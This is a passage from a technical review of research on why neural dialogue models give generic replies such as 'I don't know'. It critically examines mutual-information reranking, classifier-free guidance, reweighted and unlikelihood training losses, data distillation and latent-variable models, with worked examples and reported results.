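The gains are also less impressive than the number of improved scores suggests. Distinct-2 rose only from 0.149 to 0.150, and distinct-1 fell slightly. Csaky and colleagues did not ask people to rate the replies. They noticed that most scores kept rising long after the network had begun to memorize its training data, and suspected that some of that data also appeared in the test set. In *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, Wen, Luo and Mou (2022) later found that 23% of DailyDialog's test pairs were identical to training pairs. One network scored about 34 on a version of BLEU with the original test data, but only about 8 after they removed the duplicates and near-duplicates.

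Filtering trains the network to imitate conversations in which people say "yes" and "I don't know" less often than they really do. Even where this makes the network's replies less generic, it doesn't show whether the network had overestimated how likely generic replies were.

### Comparing "I don't know" with the human reply

Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, measured the problem using the probabilities the network assigns to replies. Their measure, Relative Utterance Quantity, is named after the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be informative. It is the percentage of messages in the training data for which the network gives the human reply a higher average log-probability per word than "I don't know." Decoding cannot affect this score, because the network only assigns probabilities to two given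 sentences.

Their baseline network, trained on DailyDialog, scored 28.5%. It rated "I don't know" above the human reply for the other 71.5% of its training messages, even though training had repeatedly raised the probability of the human replies. Entropy filtering reduced that share to 62.1%. Khayrallah and Sedoc then trained networks with many combinations of settings and picked the best by METEOR, using several human replies to each message as references. The best network trained on the unfiltered data rated "I don't know" above the human reply for only 4.7% of its training messages.

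They also asked four people to rate the replies to 100 test messages from 1 to 5.

| Network | "I don't know" ahead, training messages | "I don't know" ahead, test messages | Fluency | Coherence | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.5% | 87.8% | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Tuned | 4.7% | 64.3% | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered | 62.1% | 84.5% | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Filtered and tuned | 10.8% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
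| Human replies | – | – | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The ratings improved far less than the rankings. Tuning on the unfiltered data raised coherence by 0.3 and interestingness by 0.1. The tuned network's replies were more varied than the baseline's, with 18.0 different word pairs per hundred instead of 10.3, but raters did not prefer them. In a direct comparison on 480 messages, raters chose the tuned network's reply 36.5% of the time and the baseline's 36.3%, and the rest were ties. Filtering and tuning together produced the most interesting but least coherent replies.

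Khayrallah and Sedoc tested several vocabulary sizes and found that building words from a vocabulary of 4,000 to 8,000 word pieces generally helped. But the baseline and the tuned network both used 4,000 pieces. They differed in regularization, the techniques that keep a network from memorizing its data. One such technique is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Tuning lowered the dropout rate from 40% to zero in most places and from 20% to 10% in a few others.

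Tuning raised label smoothing from 0.2 to 0.4. Ordinary training pushes the model to give the human's next word a probability of 1. Label smoothing takes part of that target, here 40%, and divides it equally among all the words in the vocabulary. Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, had proposed it as a remedy for generic replies but had not tested it. They had noticed that a network's highest word probability kept growing as it wrote a generic reply, and they blamed over-confidence. Growing confidence is not necessarily a fault, since "know" is very likely after "I don't". The tuned network's success is consistent with their proposal, but dropout changed at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much label smoothing contributed.

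Less dropout makes memorization easier, and memorization probably explains much of the fall to 4.7% on the training data. On test messages, the tuned network still rated "I don't know" above the human reply 64.3% of the time, down from 87.8% before tuning. Much of that improvement may come from test pairs that also occurred in the training data. If 23% of the test pairs were duplicates of this kind, and each network treated them like the rest of the training data, they would account for about 15 of the 23.5 percentage points. On new messages, the rate would have fallen only from about 93% to 82%.

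### Can the objective or decoding alone explain this?

The training objective probably doesn't explain the baseline's 71.5%. Most messages in DailyDialog have one recorded reply, and a network maximises the likelihood of such a pair by giving that reply a probability close to 1. A network that rates "I don't know" higher has not maximised the objective on that pair. Other settings removed nearly all of these cases without a reward or any term that favours specific replies.

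Decoding cannot be the whole explanation either, because the model already ranks the replies this way before any search begins. Khayrallah and Sedoc conclude that researchers should correct the data or the model before they work on decoding. This is convincing for the training messages. But for a new message, even a perfect model might rank "I don't know" above the human reply, so some of the 64.3% may not be errors. Measuring that share would require knowing the true probabilities of human replies.

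LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a network on web text and treated the sentences it generated as an artificial language, so they could calculate the exact probability of every sentence. They then trained other networks on a million of these sentences. The new networks gave the language's sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. With enough passes through the data, the error disappeared for training sentences but not for new ones. The networks gave too much probability to ill-formed sentences, but not to the language's most common sentences.

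Chatbots may well have had the same fault, although the experiment did not involve messages and replies. If so, the networks assigned roughly the right probability to "I don't know" and too little to new, specific replies. This would have made the stock phrase more likely, relative to those replies, than it is in human conversation.

More data reduced the error in LeBrun and colleagues' experiment but did not eliminate it. In dialogue, better predictions did not remove the generic replies. Serban and colleagues first trained their film-script networks on 5.5 million pairs of subtitle lines, which lowered one network's perplexity from 36.6 to 27.1. An improved version with the same extra training had a perplexity of 26.8, but beam search still produced mostly generic lines from it.

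## Choosing replies by mutual information

Li and colleagues kept their likelihood-trained network but changed the score used to choose a reply. They reasoned that a good reply should also make it easier to guess the message it answers. "My name is Robert" almost certainly answers a question about the speaker's name, but "I don't know" could follow almost anything.

### Two versions of one score

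The mutual information score of a reply $y$ to a message $x$ compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

The right-hand side measures how much more probable the reply is after this message than it is in general. A reply that is equally probable after every message scores zero, however common it is. Li and colleagues added a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the general probability counts:

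$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary most-probable decoding. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the full mutual information score.

Bayes' rule leads to a second version. It states that $\log p(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(x \mid y)$, and substituting this into the score gives

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y) - \lambda \log p(x)$$

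The last term depends only on the message. It is the same for every candidate reply and cannot change their order, so Li and colleagues dropped it:

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y)$$

The first version penalises replies that are common in general, and the second favours replies that make the message easier to guess. If the probabilities are exact, both rank the replies in the same order.

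Suppose three replies have the following probabilities. The last three columns give their scores under the first version, using natural logarithms.

| Reply | After this message | In general | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.91 | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| A specific reply | 0.001 | 0.00001 | −6.91 | −1.15 | 4.61 |
| A garbled string | 0.0000001 | 0.0000000001 | −16.12 | −4.61 | 6.91 |

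After this message, "I don't know" is 20 times as probable as the specific reply, but in general it is 1,000 times as probable. The two replies score equally when $1000^\lambda = 20$, which gives $\lambda = \log 20 / \log 1000 \approx 0.43$. The specific reply scores highest between that value and $\lambda = 0.8$, above which the garbled string scores highest. At $\lambda = 1$, the score depends only on the ratio of a reply's probability after this message to its probability in general. This ratio is 1,000 for the garbled string, 100 for the specific reply and 2 for "I don't know".

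The second version ranks the replies in the same order. If the message has a probability of one in a million, then by Bayes' rule $p(x \mid y)$ is two in a million for "I don't know", one in 10,000 for the specific reply and one in 1,000 for the garbled string. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the scores are −8.52, −8.06 and −11.51, each about 6.91 lower than in the table.

Li and colleagues wrote that ungrammatical replies should in theory never win while $\lambda$ is below 1, because the first term penalises them more. This is right for a garbled string unrelated to the message, since its two probabilities are equal and its score stays very low. But a jumble of the message's own words could be far more probable after that message than elsewhere. The string in the example is of this kind, and it wins at any $\lambda$ above 0.8.

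In practice, the two versions pick different replies. One reason is that Li and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities with separately trained networks, and such estimates need not obey Bayes' rule. Another is that the versions search for replies differently. A language model can give the general probability of a reply one word at a time, so a program can apply the first version while building the reply. The second version requires $p(x \mid y)$, which the program can calculate only once the reply is complete, so the program can use this version only to compare finished replies.

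### Penalising the first words

When Li and colleagues applied the first version directly, it often selected ungrammatical replies. They therefore limited the penalty to the first $K$ words and added a term for the reply's length $n$:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{K} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) + \mu n$$

"A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models" gives two reasons for stopping the penalty early. First, the opening words largely determine the rest of the sentence, so penalizing them adds the most variety. Second, the message's influence fades as the reply grows and the penalty comes to dominate, which fits the paper's observation that ungrammatical parts tended to come late in long sentences. A penalty that faded gradually worked no better than one that stopped abruptly.

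The algorithm has three steps:

1. Within the first $K$ words, the program takes the ordinary network's log-probability for each possible next word and subtracts $\lambda$ times the log-probability that a language model gives the same word without seeing the message.
2. With a beam of 200, the program considers 200 next words for each of 200 partial replies. It moves the replies that have ended to the candidate list and keeps the best 200 unfinished ones.
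3. After at most 20 words, it adds the length term to the score of each finished reply and picks the highest.

The length term offsets the search's bias towards short replies. Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and $\mu$ with a method from machine translation that looks for the weights giving the best BLEU score on a separate set of conversations.

### Reordering a candidate list

The second algorithm needs a reverse network, which Li and colleagues trained on the same conversations with messages and replies swapped:

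1. The program runs an ordinary beam search with a beam of 200 and collects every finished reply. Whenever a reply ends, an unfinished one takes its place in the beam, so the candidate list grows much longer than 200.
2. The reverse network calculates $\log p(x \mid y)$, the log-probability of the message given each candidate.
3. The program adds up $\log p(y \mid x)$, a weighted $\log p(x \mid y)$ and a weighted length, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

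Li and colleagues again tuned the weights on BLEU and found that this tends to weight the two networks about equally. Equal weights correspond to $\lambda = 0.5$, where the specific reply scores highest in the example. Garbled strings are also less likely to be chosen here, because an ordinary beam search rarely puts them on the list.

Neither algorithm changes the network. Li and colleagues considered training on mutual information directly, but they thought this training method would be difficult to adapt to this kind of network, and they wanted to try different values of $\lambda$ without retraining each time. Because the network is still trained on likelihood, the reordering can only promote replies that this network already ranked high enough to reach the list. The first-word penalty can lead the search to other replies, but it still relies on the same network's probabilities.

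Jiang and de Rijke called the theory elegant but objected to everything it needed in practice: a reverse network, a slow beam search and weights that nobody had learned from the training data. The beam, at least, could be smaller. Li and colleagues report a BLEU score of 5.90 for reordering with a beam of 200 and 5.76 with a beam of 20, which still produced 173 candidates on average. (Their main results give 5.22 for the beam of 200, a discrepancy they don't explain.)

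### Results on Twitter and film dialogue

On Twitter messages, both algorithms improved on the ordinary network, and reordering did best.

| System | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, beam of 200 | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Ordinary network, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| First-word penalty | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Reordering | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
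| Translation system | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 |
| Translation system with neural rescoring | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 |

Greedy search alone gave about a fifth of the BLEU gain and a quarter of the distinct-2 gain that reordering achieved. Some of the rest may come from the length term, since BLEU penalises short outputs, but Li and colleagues do not report its effect separately. The test set also favoured the new score. Its compilers had selected conversations partly for relevant and interesting replies, so a dull reply was less likely to match the references.

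The film-dialogue results are harder to interpret because Li published two sets of figures. The second is in *Teaching Machines to Converse*, which describes the same training data and the same kind of test set.

| System | BLEU, 2015 paper | distinct-2, 2015 paper | BLEU, dissertation | distinct-2, dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.28 | 0.014 | 7.16 | 0.133 |
| First-word penalty | 1.74 | 0.066 | 7.60 | 0.220 |
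| Reordering | 1.44 | 0.030 | 8.26 | 0.288 |

The first-word penalty scores higher than reordering in the paper, but lower in the dissertation. Li and colleagues explained the paper's result by saying that the ordinary network's candidates for film lines were all so dull that reordering them could help little. The dissertation also introduces a more varied beam search, which might account for the change in ranking but not for the ordinary network's much higher score. Both algorithms beat ordinary beam search in both sets of results, but the results don't settle which is better for film dialogue.

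The first-word penalty removed "I don't know" from the top of the lists for simple questions. When asked its name, the network ranked "Blue!", "Peter." and "Tyler." highest. When asked its age, it gave "Twenty-eight.", "Twenty-four." and "Long.", which makes less sense. Randomly chosen replies to harder messages were livelier than before but not always relevant. For example, the network responded to "I'm losing my grip" by saying that it was the only one in the world.

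### What the judges preferred

Li and colleagues also asked people to compare the reordered replies with those of other systems on 1,000 Twitter messages, with five judges for each pair. On average, the reordered replies scored 0.11 higher than the ordinary network's and 0.08 higher than those from greedy search. If the preferred reply scored 1 and the other 0, judges chose the reordered reply over the ordinary network's 11 percentage points more often than the reverse.

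However, the instructions told judges to prefer the reply that was more specific to the conversation. Their preference therefore shows that the score made replies more specific, but it is weaker evidence that people would rather talk to the chatbot. On other days, judges rated the overall quality of the reordered replies without this instruction. The average was 3.84 out of 5, but nobody rated the ordinary network's replies in the same way.

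Reordering beat the older translation system by a larger margin, 0.29, even though the translation system's replies were more varied. So the instruction to prefer specific replies cannot have helped a system just for using many different words.

### When the list has nothing better to offer

The candidates from a beam search often differ only in punctuation or a word ending, such as "I don't know." and "I don't know!" To vary them, Li's dissertation describes a beam search that ranks the possible next words separately for each partial reply and subtracts a penalty that grows with the rank. Suppose the beam has room for two partial replies and contains "he" and "it", and the best continuations are "he is", "he has", "it is" and "it has", in that order. An ordinary search keeps "he is" and "he has". The new search penalizes "he has", the second choice after "he", more than "it is", the first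 choice after "it", so it can keep "he is" and "it is" instead.

*A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016) reports that reordering raised BLEU from 1.30 to 1.88 with an ordinary search and from 1.42 to 2.21 with a more varied one. The more varied search helped reordering most with long replies, where the score rose from 1.17 to 1.68.

*Learning to Decode for Future Success* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2017) argued that reordering often comes too late, because beam search has already discarded the interesting replies. In one example, the message asked what was up with "those two". Ordinary beam search produced a reply saying that the speaker didn't know what was going on, and reordering selected a ruder version of the same reply.

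They solved this by estimating, for each partial reply, how well the finished reply would predict the message. In the better of their two methods, they trained networks to predict the message from the first word of a reply, the first two words, and so on. Adding this estimate at every step let the search keep unusual beginnings that ordinary beam search would have dropped. To rule out length as an explanation, they forced every reply to be as long as the human one.

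| Film-dialogue replies | BLEU, all | distinct-2, all | BLEU, long replies | distinct-2, long replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 1.45 | 0.014 | 1.58 | 0.012 |
| Reordering | 1.72 | 0.030 | 1.34 | 0.027 |
| Estimate at every step | 1.87 | 0.058 | 1.52 | 0.054 |

For human replies of more than eight words, reordering lowered BLEU, and even the new method scored slightly below ordinary beam search. In the 2016 results, however, reordering raised BLEU on long replies from 0.89 to 1.17. The 2016 version also scored candidates by length and general probability, and it did not fix their length, so either difference might explain the conflict. Variety increased in every comparison. Giving the estimate more weight increased variety further, but Li, Monroe and Jurafsky found that it also made replies more likely to be irrelevant.

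### Later tests

Other researchers did not always find a benefit. In *SMRT Chatbots*, Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) reordered 100-candidate lists from a Transformer, a newer type of network, trained on DailyDialog. METEOR fell slightly, from 12.8 to 12.7, and distinct-2 fell from 0.116 to 0.101. A second system, trained on paraphrased replies, also became less varied, with distinct-2 falling from 0.174 to 0.157.

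Khayrallah and Sedoc tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 and used 0.1 because it gave the best automatic quality scores. At that weight, "I don't know" would still rank first by a wide margin in the worked example, so this was a mild version of the method. But since the smallest weight did best, the results suggest that larger ones did more harm. Their human raters only compared two systems that both used reordering, so the ratings can't show whether reordering helped.

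Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DIALOGPT*, had more success with a much larger model, trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges. They drew 16 replies at random, allowing only the ten most probable words at each step, and chose the reply from which a reverse model could best predict the message. This amounts to $\lambda = 1$, the setting at which the garbled string is chosen in the example. That setting was safer here because restricting the choice of words kept strings of improbable words out of the 16 replies.

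Compared with greedy search, distinct-2 rose from 0.263 to 0.456, while BLEU fell from 4.56 to 3.94. Judges found the reordered replies more relevant than the same model's ordinary ones in 52% of comparisons and less relevant in 40%. For informativeness, the figures were 54% and 41%. Mutual information may not account for all of these differences, because the comparison with greedy search also introduced sampling, and the average reply grew from 12 to 17 words. Still, sampling produced a varied set of replies for the reverse model to rank, which Li and colleagues' beam search often did not.

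### Relevance or diversity?

Li and colleagues called their score "diversity-promoting". Khayrallah and Sedoc objected that it measures relevance, since it depends on how well one can predict the message from the reply. The formula supports their objection because it scores each reply without reference to any other. Li and colleagues' program also always picks the top-scoring reply, so it answers the same message in the same way every time.

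The average of the full score over all messages and replies shows where the extra variety comes from:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is high if the replies to all messages together are varied, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is high if the replies to any one message are varied. Mutual information, $H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, is therefore highest when different messages get different replies but each message always gets the same one. Maximizing it addresses the original complaint that chatbots gave one answer to many messages, but doesn't help a user who asks the same question twice and wants a different answer.

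The probability of the message given the reply is also an imperfect measure of relevance, because the easiest way for a reply to raise it is to repeat the message. Zhang and colleagues' model learned to do this when they used that probability as a training reward.

### Subtracting an unconditional prediction in current models

Methods for today's language models use almost the same subtraction under other names. The best known is classifier-free guidance, which came from image generation. The program makes one prediction with the user's prompt and another without it, then moves the first further away from the second. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey of models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, gives a formula whose logarithm is, apart from a constant,

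$$(1+w)\log p(y \mid x) - w \log p(y)$$

Dividing by $1+w$ doesn't change the ranking of the replies and gives Li and colleagues' score with $\lambda = w/(1+w)$, so a guidance strength of $w = 1$ corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$. In the worked example, the specific reply scores highest when $w$ is between about 0.77 and 4. Real systems apply the formula to individual words or prediction steps, so the match is not exact for whole replies.

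Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied guidance to ordinary language models. On challenging prompts, people preferred the assistant GPT4All with guidance over the same assistant without it 75% of the time. Sanchez and colleagues present guidance mainly as a way to make a model follow its prompt, which fits Khayrallah and Sedoc's reading of the score.

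The effect of guidance on variety depends on whether one compares answers to different prompts or to the same prompt. The survey says guidance makes text more diverse because it weakens generic responses that ignore the prompt. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), a paper on image generation, says guidance makes images generated from a single prompt match it better but resemble one another more. If a program samples its outputs, the factor $1+w$ contributes to this similarity by further favoring probable outputs. At $w = 1$, it squares the ratio between any two outputs' conditional probabilities.

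Other methods subtract a prediction based on only part of the context. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the log-probability of the next word given the full text, minus its log-probability given only the earlier part, is the mutual information between that word and the recent text. It cites Li and colleagues for the measure.

To discourage dull wording, *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that needs less computation. The method runs the model once on only a start-of-text marker, stores the score the model gives each word, and subtracts a fraction of that score at each later step. This adds only 1% to 2% to the running time. The stored scores reflect how likely a word is to begin a text, so the correction is cruder than that of Li and colleagues' language model, which predicted each word from the earlier words of the reply.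 Ding and colleagues tried several alternatives and found none that was best for every task.

They combined the subtraction with a penalty on recently used words and had Qwen3-8B, an open model, continue Wikipedia passages. With a common form of sampling that excludes the least likely words, distinct-2 rose from 0.175 to 0.404. MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, rose from 2.8 to 14.7 out of 100. However, Qwen3-8B's output was extremely repetitive before the change. The MAUVE score of LLaMA-3-8B, another open model, rose only from 84.1 to 86.6. Both tests included the repetition penalty, so these gains are not evidence for the subtraction alone.

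The best strength also varied by task. Open-ended writing benefited from a strong correction, but Ding and colleagues kept the weight at 0.2 or below for a set of school maths problems, because a calculation has to repeat its numbers and symbols.

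## Training objectives and data changes that favour diverse replies

Other researchers changed what the network learns rather than reordering its candidate replies, though they did not yet reward whole replies. They reweighted the training loss, penalised overused words, removed dull examples from the training data, or built networks that determine a reply's content before generating its wording.

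### Giving common replies less weight

Likelihood training counts every recorded reply to a message equally. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Less Generic Responses in Neural Conversation Models*, argued that phrases shared by many replies therefore dominate the loss. They multiplied the loss of each message-reply pair by a weight:

$$-w(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

To find the weight, they first gave each reply a score:

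$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-0.33\,\max(0,\;n(y)-3)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-0.33\,|\ell(y)-\bar{\ell}|}$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of times the reply $y$ occurs in the training data, $\ell(y)$ is its length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length. The weight is this score divided by the highest score among the recorded replies to the same message. For a post saying that being single is pretty good, "I think so" got a weight of 0.149, while a reply about having been single for 23 years got 1.

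With unlimited data, the best model for this loss gives each reply a probability proportional to its weight times its human frequency. In the earlier example, people say "I don't know" 2% of the time and each specific reply 0.1% of the time. If the specific replies have a weight of 1, "I don't know" stops being the most probable reply only when its weight falls below 0.05. Reweighting is thus a softer version of entropy filtering, which removes pairs altogether.

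Liu and colleagues trained on seven million pairs from Chinese social media, and three people rated the replies to 500 messages. The share of replies rated readable and relevant rose from 42% to 55%, and the share that was also interesting rose from 10.6% to 18.1%. Fluency did not change. On another 100,000 messages, the number of "I don't know, either" replies fell from 3,296 to 847. Reordering by mutual information instead raised that number to 4,404, and raised the number of "I want to know, too" replies from 3,211 to 13,764.

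The frequency term contributed less to this gain than one would expect from the argument for it. On its own it left acceptance at 42%, while the length term alone raised it to 51%. Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that only about 0.5% of the replies in their data occurred more than three times. If that percentage counts every reply, including duplicates, it is hard to see how exact repeats could have dominated the ordinary loss. Much of the gain came from discouraging very short and very long replies, which would also discourage many stock phrases because they tend to be short.

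### Giving common words less weight

A finer version applies the weight to each word:

$$-\sum_{t} w(y_t)\,\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Nakamura, Sudoh and colleagues (2018), in *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation*, gave each word $c$ the weight $w(c) = f(c)^{-0.4}$, where $f(c)$ is the number of times $c$ occurs in the training data. In their subtitle data, "it" occurred about 384,000 times and "cupboard" 186 times, so a mistake on "cupboard" counted 21 times as much as a mistake on "it".

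The best model for the weighted loss gives each next word a probability proportional to its weight times its true probability. If the next word should be "it" half the time and "cupboard" 5% of the time, this model makes "cupboard" about twice as likely as "it". Nakamura and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the weighted loss has the same goal as the ordinary one, the correct distribution of words.

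Replies became much more varied. On subtitles, distinct-1 rose from 0.014 to 0.076, close to the 0.087 of human replies, while a version of BLEU that counts only single words fell from 13.3 to 12.9. On English Twitter messages, distinct-1 rose by a similar amount, but the same BLEU score fell from 10.6 to 7.5. On Japanese Twitter messages, the network's distinct-1 exceeded the human figure. Nakamura and colleagues did not ask people to rate the replies.

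They also tried the weights on an ordinary network at decoding time. They tuned this method, the mutual information penalty and plain random noise to the same BLEU score. Distinct-1 was 0.049 with the word weights, 0.048 with the penalty and 0.028 with noise, so some of the variety was available without retraining the network.

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, counted words in the network's own replies instead. Their network began 72% of its replies to test messages with "I", compared with 14% in the training data. They concluded that frequent words contribute too much to the total loss, which makes the network over-confident about them. But always picking the most probable first word would produce such a gap even if every probability were correct, so the gap doesn't show that the loss is at fault.

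In their best variant, the weight before rescaling is

$$w(c) = 1 - \frac{f(c)}{\max_{c'} f(c')}$$

where $f(c)$ is now the number of times the network has produced the word. The word it uses most gets a weight of zero, so examples of that word teach it nothing.

This loss worked only as a second stage after ordinary training. On subtitles, distinct-2 rose from 0.086 to 0.205, but further ordinary training with smaller batches had already raised it to 0.142. On Twitter, where extra training did not help, distinct-2 rose from 0.177 to 0.242 and BLEU fell from 8.77 to 8.33. Jiang and colleagues also used distinct-1 to decide when to stop training, which favours any method that can raise that score. They report that training was less stable than with the ordinary loss.

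The same experiments tested the over-confidence diagnosis more directly, with a penalty that Jiang and de Rijke had proposed a year earlier. It subtracts a multiple of the entropy of the next-word probabilities from the loss, which rewards the network for spreading probability over more words. Compared with the same amount of extra ordinary training, the penalty raised distinct-2 only from 0.142 to 0.156 on subtitles and from 0.175 to 0.182 on Twitter. A variant without a tuned strength reached 0.186 and 0.187. Over-confidence may have contributed to generic replies, but correcting it this way did less than the frequency weights.

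Researchers kept using the frequency-based loss after they had moved on from the networks it was designed for. *Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection* (2022) added it to the ordinary loss, weighting it 1.5 times as heavily.

### Unlikelihood training

Reweighting only weakens the upward push on common words. Unlikelihood training pushes chosen words down. At each position $t$ it takes a set of unwanted words $C_t$ and adds the loss

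$$-\sum_{t}\sum_{c \in C_t} \beta(c)\,\log\big(1 - p(c \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)\big)$$

The term is close to zero when an unwanted word is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. A factor $\alpha$ sets the term's weight relative to the ordinary loss.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used it against overused words. Their network writes a reply, and the loss penalises each word in it according to

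$$\beta(c) = p_{\text{model}}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(c)}{p_{\text{human}}(c)}$$

The penalty applies to a word only while its share of the network's recent output exceeds its share of human text. A frequency weight continues to apply even after the two shares match.

The researchers took a network trained on 2.2 billion Reddit examples and adapted it to Persona-Chat conversations. In the table, "frequent" words are the most common words that together make up 40% of human text, and "rarest" words make up the last 10%. F1 measures word overlap with the human reply.

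| Training and decoding | Frequent words | Rarest words | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 40.0% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Ordinary, most-probable decoding | 49.1% | 6.8% | 0.199 | 11.4 |
| Unlikelihood, $\alpha = 10$ | 45.9% | 5.8% | 0.201 | 11.9 |
| Unlikelihood, $\alpha = 100$ | 43.0% | 7.1% | 0.190 | 12.5 |
| Unlikelihood, $\alpha = 1000$ | 39.9% | 7.3% | 0.174 | 14.4 |
| Ordinary, plain sampling | 39.4% | 10.1% | 0.141 | 11.4 |

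The strongest setting, $\alpha = 1000$, brought frequent words down to the human share but made the network's predictions worse. People compared whole conversations and said which partner they would prefer for a long one. They significantly preferred the two middle settings to the ordinary network, but did not significantly prefer $\alpha = 1000$ to it.

Li, Roller and colleagues write that the learning objective is faulty because models trained with it overuse some words, failing to match simple statistics of the training data. Yet samples from the unchanged network, reported in the paper's appendix and shown in the last row, matched the human shares better than any unlikelihood setting did. As in Eikema and Aziz's translation experiments, the distortion came from most-probable decoding, not likelihood training. Li, Roller and colleagues' practical case for unlikelihood is that it brings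 word frequencies closer to human ones while keeping most-probable decoding, whose replies overlap more with the human reply, as measured by F1. This is an advantage if sampled replies are worse, but F1 cannot establish that they are, for the same reason that BLEU cannot.

### Deleting the commonest outputs and retraining

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation*, let the network's own output determine which examples to remove. Starting from 45.2 million pairs of subtitle lines, they repeated these steps:

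1. Train a network from scratch on the current data.
2. Have it answer a million messages with greedy search, and list every reply that occurs more than 100 times.
3. Compare each reply in the training data with the most similar reply on the list, using the network's own numerical summaries of the sentences.
4. Remove the 8–10% of pairs that come closest, and start again.

This produced eight networks, the last trained on 22.8 million pairs. Distinct-2 rose steadily from 0.016 to 0.050. Perplexity on ordinary conversations rose from 33.2 to 37.2, as expected after removing the most common replies.

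The first network's most common reply was "I don't know what you are talking about", which it gave to 14.6% of the million messages. The second's was "I'm not in the mood" (5.4%), the third's "I'm not an idiot" (4.1%) and the fourth's "I'm not from around here" (3.0%). After each deletion a new stock phrase became the most common, although it was less dominant than the last. The same thing happens in the paper's own example. If people choose apples 30% of the time, oranges 25% and three kinds of berry 15% each, most-probable decoding always returns "apple", and once the apples are removed it always returns "orange".

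Li, Monroe and Jurafsky judged from reading samples that later networks gave more concrete replies but were more likely to give confusing or irrelevant ones. When asked what had caused an explosion, the first network replied that it had no idea, while the seventh replied that it was "a meteor disturbance". The seventh responded to "home sir" by asking about the other person's wife.

They therefore trained a selector to pick one of the eight networks for each message. They used reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to high rewards more probable. The reward was a separate classifier's estimate of the probability that a human had written the reply. The selector still chose the network trained on all the data for 16% of messages, typically those that were vague or contained many unknown words. It chose the second, third or fourth network for about half.

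*Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (2018) took a related approach without the repeated training. It filtered the training data using a program that estimates how specific a sentence is. This produced more diverse replies and lower perplexity than filtering by length.

### Choosing what to say before choosing the words

An ordinary network makes all its choices one word at a time. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016), in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, added a choice that covers the whole reply. Before the first word, their network draws a list of random numbers $z$, called a latent variable because nothing in the training data records it. The conversation so far determines which values are likely. The network then writes the reply given both the conversation and $z$:

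$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid z, x)\,dz$$

Serban and colleagues hoped that $z$ would stand for decisions such as topic or sentiment, leaving the later steps to find the words.

This addresses the problem of probability being split among many wordings. Suppose again that "I don't know" has a probability of 2%, and that 100 ways of saying "I'm going home" have 0.1% each. If $z$ separates the two meanings cleanly, 10% of draws select going home. After such a draw, each of the 100 wordings has a probability of 1% and "I don't know" has almost none, so even a thorough beam search returns a sentence about going home. "I don't know" comes up in about 2% of draws, as often as people use it.

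Training is harder, because the computer cannot add up the probabilities over every possible $z$. It uses a helper network $q$, which receives the human reply as well as the message and estimates which values of $z$ would suit them. Training then raises a quantity that can never exceed the true log-probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x,y)}\big[\log p(y \mid z,x)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

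The first term is high if $z$ helps to reproduce the reply. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises information in $z$ that the message alone could not supply. A network can avoid the penalty entirely by ignoring $z$, but it then works like an ordinary network. To discourage this, Serban and colleagues gradually raised the weight of the second term from zero and hid a quarter of the earlier words from the part that writes the reply.

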